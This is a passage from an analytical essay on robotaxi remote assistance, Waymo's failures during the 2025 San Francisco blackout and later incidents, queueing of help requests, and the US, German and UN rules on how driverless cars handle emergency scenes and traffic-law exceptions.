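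Waymo's *Advice, not control* (2026) explains that the company's helpers do not continuously monitor any car and the car can reject their advice. A separate Event Response Team in the United States handles crashes and deals with emergency services. The Star's *Waymo defends use of remote assistance workers in US robotaxi operations* (2026) reports that only this team can move a stopped car.

Tesla also lets its remote staff drive a car themselves, at up to 10 mph. Communication delay matters much more in remote driving than in remote assistance. Markey's office cites research suggesting that a delay of 300 milliseconds can make remote driving dangerous. At 30 mph, a car travels about 13 feet in that time. May Mobility reported a worst-case delay of 500 milliseconds, during which a car at the same speed travels 22 feet.

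Waymo's typical one-way delay is about 150 milliseconds to its American centres and 250 to those abroad. The difference is small for a stationary car waiting for an answer, though the senator's report treats it as a serious safety risk. A pedestrian walks about a foot in 250 milliseconds, and the network delay hardly matters if the helper takes ten minutes to respond.

What a car does while it waits for help matters more than how long it waits. A car that has already pulled over can wait a long time without endangering or obstructing anyone. KQED's *Is Waymo Ready for Another Emergency?* (2026) reports that during the San Francisco blackout, Waymo's cars idled until a helper answered. Many were at junctions or in traffic lanes. Several companies told Markey's office that if their cars lose contact, they move to a minimal risk condition, typically at the side of the road.

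Helpers can also be wrong. The NTSB found that a Waymo car illegally passed a school bus with its stop sign out after a helper gave the car incorrect information. All seven companies said that their cars would ignore dangerous advice. A car can reject advice that would make it hit something its sensors have detected, but it is much less able to check a helper's answer about a scene its software couldn't interpret. Smith raises the opposite possibility, that the helper is right and the car rejects everything the helper proposes.

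Koopman (2026), in *Waymo Tap-Dances about Overseas Remote Drivers*, thinks the industry's distinction between advising and driving is the wrong focus. Koopman says that all robotaxis have remote drivers, and that the question is whether the car and its helper are acceptably safe together. The distinction matters for engineering, since remote steering tolerates less delay than advice does. It matters less for judging safety, because a helper who wrongly tells a waiting car to go may cause the same crash as one who steers it into traffic.

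A car that misreads a scene may never send a request for human help. SFist's *Passenger Films Waymo Driving Through Lit Firework, Another Empty Robotaxi Catches Fire* (2026) reports that on 4 July 2026, a passenger filmed her Waymo driving into a lit firework in the middle of a San Francisco intersection. Nobody was hurt.

### Seventy helpers for 3,000 cars

In February 2026, Waymo had a fleet of about 3,000 cars and about 70 remote helpers on duty worldwide at any time, including the Event Response Team. Waymo's own statement and Axios' *Senator calls for federal oversight of remote helpers for autonomous vehicles* (2026) both give 70 as the number on duty, although KQED wrote that the company "employs" 70. Covering one desk day and night takes at least four people working 40 hours a week, so Waymo probably needs around 300 helpers to keep 70 on duty.

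That is about 43 cars for each helper. Whether there are enough helpers depends on how often the cars request help and how long each response takes. None of the seven companies would tell Markey how often its cars request help.

The staffing figure does set a rough limit on how often the cars can request help. Waymo's cars were driving more than 4 million miles a week, or about 24,000 an hour. If each request took two minutes, which is a guess, 70 helpers who did nothing else could answer 2,100 an hour. The fleet could therefore average no more than about one request every 11 miles without its helpers falling behind. Quicker helpers could handle more, and the true rate of requests may be far lower.

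### A queue that grows

Suppose 20 helpers serve 800 cars, a ratio close to Waymo's, and each request takes two minutes. One helper can clear 30 requests an hour, so 20 can clear 600. If each car sends one request every four hours on an ordinary day, the helpers receive 200 requests an hour, and on average fewer than seven helpers are busy.

Then the traffic lights fail, and each car asks once an hour. Now 800 requests arrive every hour, 200 more than the helpers can clear. After an hour, a new request has 200 others ahead of it. At 600 an hour, it will wait 20 minutes. In general, if requests arrive faster than helpers can clear them,

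wait = t × (A − C) / C

where t is the time since the surge began, A is the number of requests arriving each hour and C is the number the helpers can clear.

| Situation | Requests per hour | Capacity per hour | Wait for a request made after one hour | Helpers needed to keep up |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary day | 200 | 600 | Almost none | 7 |
| Each car asks once an hour | 800 | 600 | 20 minutes | 27 |
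| The same, but each request takes four minutes | 800 | 300 | 100 minutes | 54 |

The formula overstates the wait somewhat, because a car stuck in the queue cannot send a second request. With that correction, the wait after the first hour is about 13 minutes instead of 20, and it later levels off near 20. But stopped cars also block other cars, which may then need help themselves. Helpers may also take longer over unfamiliar scenes, and the last row shows how much that adds to the wait.

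A company that looks only at ordinary days will not expect any of this. If cars get into trouble independently, the number of requests in an hour is rarely far from the average. With an average of 200, the typical variation is about the square root of 200, or 14. Ten helpers can clear 300 requests an hour, so they would almost never fall behind. Managers could watch the queue for years and conclude that half of their 20 helpers were unnecessary.

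In a blackout, the cars' requests for help are no longer independent, because the same dead traffic lights trigger them all at once. Years of normal days provide almost no evidence about how large such a surge could be. If every car requested help every ten minutes, the company would need 160 helpers, though fewer than seven would be busy on a normal day. It can call in extra staff, but the queue starts growing before they arrive.

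A large company with a national fleet can pool its helpers, so if the power fails in one city, those who normally serve the others can help. This works as long as the trouble stays local, but a faulty software update sent to every car could cause a surge in requests for help in all the cities at once.

### The San Francisco blackout

On 20 December 2025, a fire at an electrical substation cut power to nearly a third of San Francisco. The most detailed public account is *Reply Comments of the San Francisco Municipal Transportation Agency* (2026), which the agency filed with the state's utilities regulator on behalf of the city's police, fire and emergency departments.

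The first fire crew reached the substation at 2.20 pm and found a Waymo car blocking traffic. Firefighters had to move it so that other crews could get in. Between noon and 11 pm, 829 Waymo cars operated in the outage area. They made 1,593 stops of more than two minutes, according to figures Waymo gave the regulator. That is an average of nearly two stops per car, although KQED and SFCTA, the county transportation authority, both reported that more than 1,500 robotaxis had stalled.

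In 96 per cent of these stops, the car eventually drove on without being retrieved. Someone had to move it in the other 64 or so. Waymo told KQED that its own crews and tow trucks had made 62 retrievals and that first responders had moved two cars, but the city has records of at least four incidents in which first responders moved one. Waymo has kept the length and location of the stops confidential, so the city can't tell how long a typical one lasted.

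Emergency dispatchers also had to compete for Waymo's attention. They were already handling about 40 per cent more emergency calls than on an average day. Between about 3 pm and 8 pm, they made 31 calls to the company's hotline for first responders, totalling more than two and a half hours. One dispatcher spent 53 minutes on a single call, mostly on hold. Eventually the mayor contacted Waymo directly.

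At 5.14 pm, an ambulance set out for a location near Natoma Street and 7th Street, but a disabled Waymo blocked its way. Staff called the hotline at 5.28 and again at 5.55 to ask when a crew would arrive. The ambulance was 40 minutes late. SFMTA does not say what happened to the patient.

At 5.32 pm, firefighters went to a fire near Grant Avenue, and the city sent self-driving companies an automatic message to avoid the area. It sent another at 5.37, but a Waymo car still blocked the avenue and delayed a fire crew. A dispatcher called Waymo at 5.43 and was still on hold ten minutes later.

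Waymo suspended its service at 5.55 pm, but most reports of trouble came between 6 and 8 pm. Refusing new passengers does not clear cars already on the street. The city recorded 42 incidents involving automated vehicles that afternoon and evening, compared with six the previous Saturday. In seven of them, Waymo cars blocked public transport, delaying one transit vehicle by 41 minutes. SFMTA thinks its staff were too busy to record many more. It also admits that it can't cleanly separate trouble caused by the cars from trouble caused by the power cut.

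The driving software handled most of the junctions with dead signals. Waymo says its cars crossed more than 7,000 of them that day. It blames the stops on a backlog of requests to confirm the four-way-stop procedure, which delayed answers and added to the congestion. The confirmations made each car safer, and Waymo had introduced them as a precaution when its fleet was much smaller, but that day hundreds of cars needed them at once.

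A shortage of helpers may not be the whole explanation. The 1,593 stops averaged about 145 an hour over 11 hours. If Waymo had 70 helpers on duty in December, as it did two months later, and each request took two minutes, they could have handled up to 2,100 an hour. But the requests may have arrived in bursts or taken much longer than two minutes, and the count leaves out cars that got a quick answer.

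Smith speculates that poor handling of requests for help may have been another cause. He has seen companies in the industry sort and assign requests poorly when there are more requests than helpers. Photographs of the blackout show some Waymo cars blocking others. If helpers answer requests in order of arrival, they may spend time on a car that can't move until someone frees the one in front. Answering the front car first could release the whole line.

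### What Waymo changed

Within days, Waymo began sending its cars more information about power cuts so they could cross dark junctions more decisively. At a city hearing in March 2026, its representatives said the company had also changed how its operations team responds to outages and made it easier to add staff during major incidents. SFCTA adds that Waymo gave its hotline staff more training and set up a system for deciding which problems to deal with first.

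The software change is probably the most useful, because it reduces the number of requests. In the queue example, cutting them from 800 an hour to 400 removes the backlog without new staff. But each confirmation that Waymo drops also gave a person a chance to notice a mistake by the car, such as overlooking one of the police officers who directed traffic during the blackout.

The other changes are hard to judge because Waymo would not say at the hearing how many people it had added, how long its stalled cars had blocked traffic or when it would have enough capacity to answer faster. It also wouldn't commit to having its software directly receive the city's warnings to avoid an area, which might have kept the car off Grant Avenue. Waymo analyses demand and can add helpers to match it, according to Chinmay Jain, a product director at the company, but the analysis would have to include days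 like 20 December.

The hotline had already failed during an emergency on 8 June 2025. According to SFMTA, dispatchers made five calls totalling 38 minutes without an effective response, and Waymo dealt with the problem only after the mayor sent a text. The second failure, six months later, suggests that the company had not prepared for the problem to recur on a larger scale. A state law in force since July 2026 requires companies to answer such calls within 30 seconds.

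### The Fourth of July

The next big test came on 4 July 2026, when more than 100,000 people went to San Francisco's waterfront for the fireworks. News Anyway reports that Waymo cars got stuck in the traffic and trapped shuttle buses carrying people home. *July 4 Waymo gridlock in SF after dozens choke streets* (ABC7 San Francisco, 2026) reports that dozens of the cars were stranded in the Presidio, a large park beside the Golden Gate Bridge, while *Fourth Of July Gridlock Killed Waymo's High-Tech Self-Driving Cars* (Clark, 2026) puts the number at around a dozen.

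Some of the cars ran out of battery, and crews had to tow them. At the corner of Lake and Arguello streets, one disabled car held up a line of other Waymos, which sat behind it instead of driving round. SFist quotes a resident who watched human drivers slowly realise that the robotaxis weren't moving and pass them one at a time. The queue behind them stretched far into the Presidio.

Waymo blamed extreme congestion, and Gazetteer SF's *Take me Waymo, I'm home* reports that it also mentioned unplanned road closures. Waymo didn't mention a backlog of requests for remote help in either statement. The traffic lights had power that evening, so we can't tell from it whether the repair for dark junctions works. The evening does show that the repair was narrow, because it prepared the cars for another blackout but not for the crowd that stopped them.

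In both incidents, though, stationary cars blocked others, and Waymo had to send people to clear the street. With more remote helpers, Waymo might have guided cars around the stationary one at Lake and Arguello, but remote helpers can't recharge a battery. The number of roadside crews limits recovery, just as the number of helpers limits advice, and the crews have to get through the same traffic.

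Afterwards, Waymo temporarily withdrew its cars from San Francisco's freeways, and the mayor asked the state to make companies prove that their cars can cope with major disruptions before deploying them at scale. On 1 March, between the blackout and the fireworks, a Waymo had blocked an ambulance on its way to a mass shooting in Austin, Texas. Only one car was involved and no surge of requests overwhelmed the helpers, so more staff would not necessarily have prevented it.

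### When a whole fleet fails

Blackouts also confuse human drivers, and some would have blocked junctions on 20 December even without Waymos in the city. But a human driver who hesitates doesn't need permission from an office that is busy with 800 others. Human drivers also react differently from one another. At Lake and Arguello, a few worked out that they could pass, and others followed them. Cars running the same software tend to make the same mistake, as when three Waymos drove into one freeway construction zone.

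The average number of breakdowns doesn't show whether recovery crews can keep up, because it doesn't show how many cars fail at once. Two fleets of 800 cars could each average eight breakdowns a day and have crews who can recover 20 cars a day. In the first, eight cars break down every day, and the crews easily keep up. In the second, no cars break down for 99 days, and all 800 stop on the hundredth. The crews then need 40 days to clear the streets, and ambulances have to find a way through in the meantime.

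Uniform software also has an advantage. Waymo could send its update for dark junctions to the whole fleet, while nobody can retrain every human driver in San Francisco. When one car gets stuck, the company can also keep others from getting stuck there if it closes the street to them within minutes. The incidents at Grant Avenue and at Lake and Arguello suggest that Waymo was not yet doing this reliably.

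Taking cars off the road early would also help, since parked cars need few helpers. During the blackout, Waymo told its cars to pull over and park, then brought them back to their depots in waves. The earlier a company does this, the fewer cars get stuck, but it will sometimes strand passengers over a power cut that lasts ten minutes. That seems acceptable in a city with other transport. It would be much harder to justify in a city where many people depended on robotaxis to get home or to evacuate.

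SFMTA worries more about an earthquake, which could damage roads and start fires while cutting both power and communications. Cars might then be unable to reach remote helpers, however many were on duty, and cars that waited for them in traffic lanes could block evacuation routes. A company could test how its cars would behave by cutting a small part of its fleet off from remote help for an hour on a quiet night, with crews standing by, and counting how many cars got out of the traffic lanes unaided.

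## Rules in place of smarter machines

A city cannot hire more helpers for Waymo or repair its software, but lawmakers can change what the company's cars have to cope with. Premise 4 relies on this. Some rules take work off the engineers, while others only tell them to do it. Suppose a fire engine needs to get down a street and a driverless car is in the way. Lawmakers could respond with any of four kinds of rule:

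- An exclusion rule keeps the car out of the situation. The fire department might close the street to driverless cars as soon as it gets the call.
- An adaptation rule changes the road or what other people do. Every fire engine might have to carry a radio beacon that the cars can detect.
- An override rule gives a person authority over the car, so that a firefighter can have it moved.
- A bare duty orders the car to get out of the way and leaves its maker to work out how.

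If a fleet meets n emergency scenes a year, gets in the way at a share p of them, and causes an average delay of d each time, then

total delay = n × p × d

In an invented example, driverless cars come across 1,000 emergency scenes a year, get in the way at 2 per cent of them and cause a 20-minute delay each time, for a total of 400 minutes. Keeping the cars away from half the scenes would reduce the total to 200 minutes. Beacons would also reduce it to 200 if they halved the share of scenes at which a car gets in the way. Letting firefighters move a car within five minutes would reduce it to 100, and all three measures together would reduce it to 25. A legal duty alone would leave the total at 400 until engineers found a way to lower the 2 per cent share, though a fine would give the company a reason to pay for that work.

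Exclusion and override rules also work when a car does not detect that it is in trouble, a situation in which many fallbacks fail. A dispatcher or firefighter recognizes the problem, and the car only has to receive an instruction.

### The federal letter

On 8 July 2026, four days after the fireworks gridlock in San Francisco, NHTSA's administrator, Jonathan Morrison, wrote to the developers of driverless cars. NHTSA (2026) had found a "clear pattern" of these cars interfering with police and other first responders. The cars had driven into active emergency scenes, blocked ambulances and firefighters, and failed to respond to flashing lights, flares, smoke, fire and traffic cones. Morrison called this a "functional insufficiency", which is the ISO 21448 term for a weakness in the design itself. He denied that emergency scenes are rare or extreme "edge cases".

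He is right about emergency scenes in general. Large cities have them every day, so a developer can hardly claim to be surprised by them. A particular scene can still be new, because hoses, cones, smoke and people waving their arms can combine in so many ways. But a developer should have a safe response to emergency scenes before release, even without having seen every combination.

The letter imposed only a general duty. Kara Fischer of the law firm Holland & Knight points out in *Green Lights and Red Flags* (2026) that it named no company and set no performance standard. In it, NHTSA told developers to bring their solutions to meetings by the end of July, and warned that it would keep using its enforcement powers against those who did not deal with significant safety problems. On 30 July the agency invited comments on new federal guidance covering emergency responders, remote assistance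 and what cars should do after a crash. It also announced a three-year, $5 million partnership with an SAE affiliate to develop a national performance standard.

That standard will be hard to write. NHTSA's *Trump's Transportation Department to AV Developers* notes that it must meet the strict objectivity requirements of the Vehicle Safety Act, the law under which the agency regulates cars. A requirement to "respond appropriately to an emergency scene" is not objective enough. The agency would need a repeatable test, with the fire engine, cones and flares in specified positions. A developer could then train its cars on that arrangement. Varying the arrangement at random would make the test harder to game, but then two companies might not face equally difficult scenes.

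A bill from Kevin Mullin, a Democratic congressman from California, would require a 24-hour hotline with a 30-second response time, let officials close an area to driverless cars for up to 72 hours, and give NHTSA two years to set minimum performance standards for dealing with emergency responders. Most of these measures already exist in California. Congress is unlikely to act on the bill this session, according to The Legal 500's *California Enacts New Emergency Response Requirements For Autonomous Vehicle Manufacturers* (2026).

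### California's rules

California passed its main law on the subject in 2024, and the rules for first responders took effect on 1 July 2026. The governor signed a further law, SB 1246, on 30 September 2026, and it takes effect in July 2028. Most of the provisions do more than set requirements for how the cars behave.

| Provision | In force | Kind of rule |
|---|---|---|
| Electronic orders to leave or avoid an emergency area | July 2026 | Exclusion |
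| DMV limits on a fleet's size, locations, speed or weather | 2026 | Exclusion |
| Hotline and in-car voice link, each answered within 30 seconds | July 2026 | Override |
| Access to manual controls for police and firefighters | July 2026 | Override |
| Notices of noncompliance for traffic violations | July 2026 | Bare duty |
| Local technicians who can move or tow a car | July 2028 | Override |
| Warnings to cities when a whole fleet fails | July 2028 | Adaptation |
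| Penalties for blocking responders for over 30 minutes | July 2028 | Bare duty with a price |

Under the California Legislature's *Assembly Bill No. 1777* (2024), an emergency official can send a company a message that identifies an area and how long to avoid it. The company then has two minutes to direct its fleet to leave or stay away. The deadline is for sending that instruction, so the area may not be clear when the two minutes end. A car travelling at 20 mph covers two-thirds of a mile in two minutes, and could enter the area before it receives the instruction.

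The order removes nearly all the difficulty for cars outside the area, since they only need another route. A car already inside has to get out past smoke, flares and traffic cones, which NHTSA listed among the things driverless cars had failed to respond to. The car may do less harm by staying put until someone moves it. Such orders also suit a fire that lasts for hours much better than an ambulance that passes in seconds, because someone has to define the area and send the message first.

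The California DMV may restrict or temporarily suspend the permit of a company whose cars enter a closed area, according to its *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit* (2026).

Besides setting how fast a remote operator must answer, the hotline rule requires that the operator be able to immobilise the car, move it as an official directs or let the official move it. Each car must also have a voice link that connects a nearby officer to an operator within 30 seconds. If the car has manual controls, the company must give police and firefighters access to the controls and train them to use them.

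An incident near Redwood City in August 2025 suggests how much this could help. A driverless car got stranded near a burning grass field, and nobody could redirect it. A highway patrol officer needed about 30 minutes to get into the car and move it, according to *Senator Cortese's SB 1246 Advances, Putting Autonomous Vehicle Companies on the Hook*, from the senator's office. An officer with training and access to the controls should be able to do this in a few minutes.

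Overrides work less well on a moving car. In *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents*, Potter (2026) describes how a Waymo tried to pass patrol cars holding back traffic on Interstate 280 on 6 November 2026, and an officer swerved in front of it to make it slow down. The officers had legal authority over every driver on that road, but no quick way to enforce it on a car that had failed to recognize what they were doing. A car at 65 mph travels more than half a mile in the 30 seconds the company is allowed for answering the phone.

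### Tickets for a company

Before July 2026, California police could ticket only a licensed human. When officers in San Bruno watched a Waymo make an illegal U-turn, they had no driver to cite. Police can now issue a notice of noncompliance to the manufacturer, which is responsible for correcting the car's behaviour, a DMV spokesman told the Los Angeles Times in *Robotaxis that violate California rules of the road will soon be ticketed* (2026). The company must send the notice within 72 hours to the DMV, which reviews the incident. A notice creates no presumption that the car is unsafe, and the company can contest it.

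Ahmed Banafa, an engineering professor at San José State University, told CBS News in *Driverless cars in California can now get traffic tickets* that he expects the notices to force companies to improve. In the same article, Dave Cortese, the state senator who wrote SB 1246, said the new DMV rules may not change much in the short term. Koopman told ABC7 News in *Driverless cars can now get citations* that a ticket for several hundred dollars means little to a big company, so recording violations may be enough, depending on what happens next.

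I think the notices are most valuable as a public record. Sorted by type of mistake, they would show whether a company keeps making the same mistakes, although a notice does not itself make the car any better at U-turns. The DMV would have to publish them with each fleet's mileage, since a fleet that doubles in size will probably collect more notices even if its driving improves.

### What SB 1246 adds

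From July 2028, companies will have to send a local technician immediately when a car crashes, gets stuck or obstructs traffic, or when an emergency official asks for one. If a whole fleet fails, the company must tell the affected cities where its cars are and what condition they are in. If a driverless taxi has no manual controls, remote staff must be able to put it in neutral so that responders can push it.

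Local crews have had to do much of this work themselves. Cal Cities, an association of California's cities, argued for the bill in *Robotaxi bill strengthens emergency responses, empowers cities* (2026), partly because taxpayers should not pay to move stalled robotaxis. Until the technicians start work, the override rules have the side effect of reducing the pressure on Waymo to send its own people quickly, since they make it easier for firefighters to move its cars.

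Legislators loosened the bill's requirements before passing it. One version required technicians to arrive within 10 minutes, and a later one allowed 20 minutes and let them be late in a tenth of cases, according to an analysis for the California Legislature. The same amendments relaxed a proposed staffing ratio from one remote worker for every three cars to one for every five. Even that ratio would have required 600 people on duty for a fleet of 3,000 cars, when Waymo had about 70 on duty. The enacted law requires the DMV to publish guidelines on reasonable response times instead of setting a time limit.

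The official summary on CalMatters' *SB 1246* (2026) mentions no ratio in the final law. The law does require enough communications capacity for the largest number of remote sessions possible at once. That could prevent a jammed network, but the problem in the San Francisco blackout was that too few calls were answered. A network that can carry 800 calls is little use if only 20 people are there to answer them.

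An earlier version also prohibited driverless taxis from interfering with emergency operations, without specifying how to comply. It gave companies 5 minutes to clear an obstruction if the car could still drive and 30 minutes if it needed a crew or a tow truck. Engineers would have learned nothing new from the prohibition, whereas a company can at least use a deadline to work out how many crews to hire.

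The final law's penalty is modest. SFCTA's *New State Laws Support the Portal and Set Rules for Autonomous Vehicles* explains that a company can owe up to $10,000 per vehicle if a car blocks responders for more than 30 minutes after officials ask for a technician. A patient in cardiac arrest may die long before that. Keeping one technician on duty day and night at a hypothetical $40 an hour would cost about $350,000 a year, equal to 35 maximum penalties. A company that cared only about this penalty might therefore hire too few technicians. The risk of losing its permit is probably a stronger incentive, and breaking the bill's other requirements can bring further penalties of up to $5,000.

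*California Senate Bill 1246 would disrupt autonomous vehicle regulatory modernization* (2026), from the Reason Foundation, a libertarian research organisation, criticised an April draft of the bill as rigid and prescriptive and favoured standards based on performance. The objection has some merit, because a company whose cars nearly always free themselves would still have to pay to keep technicians nearby. A limit on the total minutes its cars may block responders would let it choose the cheaper method. But such a limit requires reliable figures on how long cars block the road, and Waymo has kept the lengths of its blackout stops confidential. SB 1246 will require companies to report such figures every quarter, so California may be able to use them to write a good performance standard after 2028.

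EMS1's *Texas tightens robotaxi rules after emergency response incidents* (2026) reports that Texas has also adopted new requirements, including licensing, emergency response plans and stronger oversight, after robotaxis blocked first responders. A licence works as an exclusion rule if the state is willing to withdraw it. A response plan works as an override rule if it gives paramedics a quick way to move the car. If it only includes a promise that the car will yield, it is little more than a bare duty.

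### Have the rules worked?

It is too early to say much about the emergency rules. They had been in force for only three days on the Fourth of July, when an early order to avoid the Presidio might have kept more Waymos from joining the jam.

The freeway incidents are more informative, because the law already imposed a bare duty not to drive into closed roadworks and Waymo had strong commercial reasons to obey it. Waymo paused freeway service in May 2026 and filed a recall report the next month describing more than a dozen incursions. It resumed the service later that year, and in November its cars again drove into a closed work zone. According to CBS News, California's DMV complained that this happened despite the repairs and an earlier restriction on the company.

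The DMV's ban worked immediately, because a car that stays off the freeway cannot drive into freeway roadworks. However, the ban does not make the cars better at recognising roadworks on city streets, and it stops every freeway trip to prevent trouble on a small share of them. A narrower rule could exclude the cars only from work zones, but road agencies would then have to publish every closure accurately and immediately. This adaptation rule could fail if a crew started an hour early or placed its cones one exit further back than planned, because the cars' map would then be wrong.

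### School buses

Emergency scenes often call for judgement, but a stopped school bus rarely does. Drivers have to stop when its red lights flash and its stop arm is out. Lawmakers and bus makers have already arranged for the bus to signal when children may be crossing, so this should be the likeliest place for clear rules to replace smarter machines.

NHTSA opened an investigation in October 2025 after a Waymo vehicle drove around a stopped school bus in Atlanta. In a letter to Waymo on 20 November, the Austin school district counted 19 illegal passes of its school buses since the start of the school year. Five of them came after Waymo had told the district about software updates meant to fix the problem. The district asked Waymo to suspend service during the hours when buses pick up and drop off children, and Waymo refused. In December, Waymo recalled about 3,000 vehicles over the problem,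 but more illegal passes followed.

The school bus rule removed the need to decide who should go first. The car still had to recognise a bus from any angle, tell a flashing red light from an amber one, work out whether the road has a median that exempts oncoming traffic, and stay stopped until the signals end. Asking a person did not help in the case where the NTSB found that a remote helper gave the car wrong information. A clear rule helps investigators and courts identify a mistake afterwards, but it does much less to prevent one.

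The exclusion rule the district proposed would have stopped the passes during those hours, whatever their cause. But at the crash rates Waymo reports for Austin, the city could have expected nearly three more injury crashes for every million miles of Waymo driving that human drivers took over. Nobody has a comparable figure for the chance that a Waymo making one of these passes hits a child.

Keeping the service running may therefore reduce overall risk, but that does not fully justify it. The extra danger falls on children, who get none of the convenience, and Waymo knew about the defect. Waymo could also have accepted a smaller exclusion, using the district's bus routes and timetables to keep its cars off those streets while buses were due and still serving the rest of the city. Some cars would still have met a late bus, but far fewer.

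### Asking everyone else to adapt

Andrew Ng, who had led Baidu's AI work, made the best-known case for adaptation rules in 2018. Critics had asked how a driverless car would cope with someone on a pogo stick. Ng replied that it made more sense to work with governments to ask people to be lawful and considerate than to build an AI that could handle pogo sticks. People learned long ago to keep off railway tracks rather than expect trains to avoid them.

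Rodney Brooks objected that the cars' great promise had been to end traffic deaths, and that Ng had now made this depend on everybody else changing their behaviour. Pedestrians would also get nothing in return for the time they lost walking to the next crossing so that somebody else's car could be simpler, unlike passengers, who choose to ride and enjoy the trip. Peter Norton, a historian of technology, describes a precedent in *Fighting Traffic* (2008). American motoring groups in the 1920s promoted the idea of "jaywalking", which helped turn streets that everyone had used into places for cars.

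Pedestrians gain if the cars are safer than the drivers they replace. But Waymo reports 93 per cent fewer injury crashes with pedestrians on streets where people have not changed how they walk, so at least one company has achieved most of this gain without Ng's bargain.

The Tempe crash is a better reason for doubt, because Uber's system in effect relied on everyone using crosswalks, and Elaine Herzberg was crossing outside one. Small children, drunk people and people with dementia will not reliably follow such a rule either, and a car that depends on it will be most dangerous to them.

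Adaptation works better when organisations do it rather than the public. A highway contractor can transmit the position of its cones, and a fire department can fit beacons to a few hundred engines. Both are far easier than retraining every pedestrian. The companies that benefit could pay for the equipment. The cars would still need to cope when a beacon's battery is flat, but they would have to detect cones and fire engines without a signal less often.

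Traffic rules never covered much of what drivers do for one another. *Mind, Machine, and Society*, a Harvard thesis written weeks after the Tempe crash, cites eye contact at junctions and ordinary courtesy. It also observes that neither drivers nor police treat the posted speed limit as the real one. People wrote traffic law for human drivers, who bend it when it makes no sense.

### When a car should break a rule

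*Exceptional Driving Principles for Autonomous Vehicles* (D'Amato, Dancel and colleagues, 2022) argues that there is "no need for new laws" to determine when a car may break a traffic rule, because traffic codes are part of a larger body of law that already covers emergencies. Courts recognise a defence of necessity, under which a driver admits breaking the law but shows that there was no other reasonable way to avoid a greater harm. In *Leming v. Texas*, judges accepted that a driver may leave the lane to avoid a fallen branch or a stray cyclist.

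From this they derive a short set of principles, in order of priority:

1. The car owes a duty of care to every road user, and may not endanger one to save another.
2. It may break a traffic rule to avoid an imminent collision, if no lawful manoeuvre would work, obeying would do more harm, and nobody else loses the care they are owed.
3. Otherwise it obeys every explicit rule, including speed limits that most human drivers ignore.
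4. Where a rule calls for judgement, with words such as "practicable", it may choose whatever keeps traffic moving without unreasonable risk.

To apply these rules, the planning software tracks two distances. The larger is the space the car must leave others, given its speed, the road surface and how people can reasonably be expected to move. The smaller is the distance that counts as a collision. For example, if a pedestrian steps out on a two-lane road with a double yellow line and braking is not enough, the car crosses the line when the other lane is empty, then returns. If a vehicle is coming the other way, the car stays in its lane and brakes as hard as it can, even if it will hit the pedestrian, because swerving would endanger someone who was not involved.

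This is a good answer to the cases it covers. Engineers don't have to calculate whose life is worth more, and a car can follow it using measurements it already makes. The paper also has a sensible rule for failing sensors: assume that a hazard is still there after losing sight of it. Under that rule, the Cruise car might have stayed where it was instead of driving on with a woman underneath it. But it had misread the crash without registering any failure, so it might never have applied the rule.

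Legal theorists have long doubted that anybody can write such a list in full. H. L. A. Hart, a British legal philosopher, argued in *The Concept of Law* (1961) that a rule can have exceptions that nobody can list completely. Lawmakers cannot foresee every combination of facts. They also haven't decided what they want in cases they never imagined, so even perfect foresight of the facts would not complete the list. This problem is especially awkward for engineers because driving produces so many rare situations, and they have to give the car some instruction before each one arises.

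One of the paper's own examples supports Hart. In *People v. Morris*, a California case about reckless driving on the way to a hospital, the judge wrote that nobody has to "bleed to death at the altar of the Vehicle Code". The principles leave out this legal exception, because they allow a car to break rules only when a collision is imminent. A driverless taxi with a bleeding passenger would have to wait at every red light, even at an empty junction. There may be good reasons for that, since a car cannot easily tell a real emergency from a passenger in a hurry.

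Brooks's blocked street, which he could leave only by driving the wrong way, is another. There was no risk of a collision and the sign was clear, so under these principles an empty car would stay there. D'Amato and colleagues accept that strict obedience can slow traffic, and advise developers who think a rule is pointless to take it up with regulators. That is a reasonable way to change a bad speed limit, but it is too slow to help a car that is already stuck with an ambulance behind it.

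Frederick Schauer, an American legal scholar, defended strict rules in *Playing by the Rules* (1991). He argued that a rule that gives way whenever obeying it looks unwise is hardly a rule, and that predictability can be worth some bad results. This applies strongly to a fleet, because a developer who wrongly decides that a red light doesn't matter might send thousands of cars through it, while a human driver who makes the same mistake sends only one.

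The two sides are partly answering different questions. Courts can judge nearly any case afterwards under existing law without a list of exceptions, because a standard such as necessity lets a jury consider facts that no legislator foresaw. An engineer who turns that standard into conditions a car can check has to leave some exceptions out, and D'Amato and colleagues sensibly kept the ones that would be dangerous to omit. The remaining omissions mostly cause cars to get stuck, which is tolerable on a quiet street but not in front of a fire station.

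Traffic law can already handle many of the remaining cases by letting someone grant an exception on the spot. A police officer can wave traffic through a red light, and no code has to list the reasons. With driverless cars, an officer at the scene can do the same through the voice link and the override. On Brooks's street there may be no officer, and the obvious substitute is a remote helper who can look through the car's cameras and approve driving 50 yards the wrong way.

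That would give a company's employee a power that ordinary drivers lack, and the company profits when its cars keep moving. A state that allowed it could limit such manoeuvres to walking pace and make the company report every one. If helpers kept approving the same illegal turn at the same corner, the city would know to change the sign there.

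## Approval, monitoring and liability

German law already gives a person outside the car a power much like this. Since 2021, Germany's Road Traffic Act has allowed cars to drive in approved areas with nobody at the wheel, provided that a human "technical supervisor" is responsible for them. If such a car could continue only by breaking a traffic rule, it has to bring itself to a minimal risk condition, propose a manoeuvre and send the supervisor enough data to judge it. The supervisor decides whether the car may go ahead. This procedure would probably get an empty car out of Brooks's blocked street.

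The supervisor can work from an office and need not watch every car continuously. The Act sets no limit on how many cars one supervisor may oversee, so a blackout could still produce a queue like the one in San Francisco. A company also needs approval for the car and for the area before service starts, so an official has to decide what counts as safe enough long before the cars have driven enough miles to establish how safe they are.

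### Approval on a safety case

UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* (2026) reports that the UN forum where governments agree common vehicle standards adopted the first global rules for automated driving systems on 24 June 2026. One text, UN Regulation 185, is for countries where an authority approves each type of vehicle before sale, and countries that apply it will recognise one another's approvals. A parallel "global technical regulation" is also meant for countries such as the United States, where manufacturers certify their own vehicles.

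A treaty notice from the United Nations (2026) gave governments six months from 30 July to object to Regulation 185, its global rules for self-driving cars. The regulation will fail if more than a fifth of them object. The Straits Times' *First global rules adopted for self-driving cars, says UN* (2026) gives January 2027 as the starting date, whereas UN News expected the rules to take effect within about a month. The European Union already requires manufacturers to document that a fully automated vehicle is free of unreasonable risk before the type can be approved.

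Under the UN rules, a manufacturer must run an audited safety management system that covers how it designs, tests, releases and monitors its automated driving system (ADS). It must submit a safety case and show that its simulations are good enough to rely on. Once the cars are on the road, it must monitor them, report serious events to the authorities and keep recorded data available.

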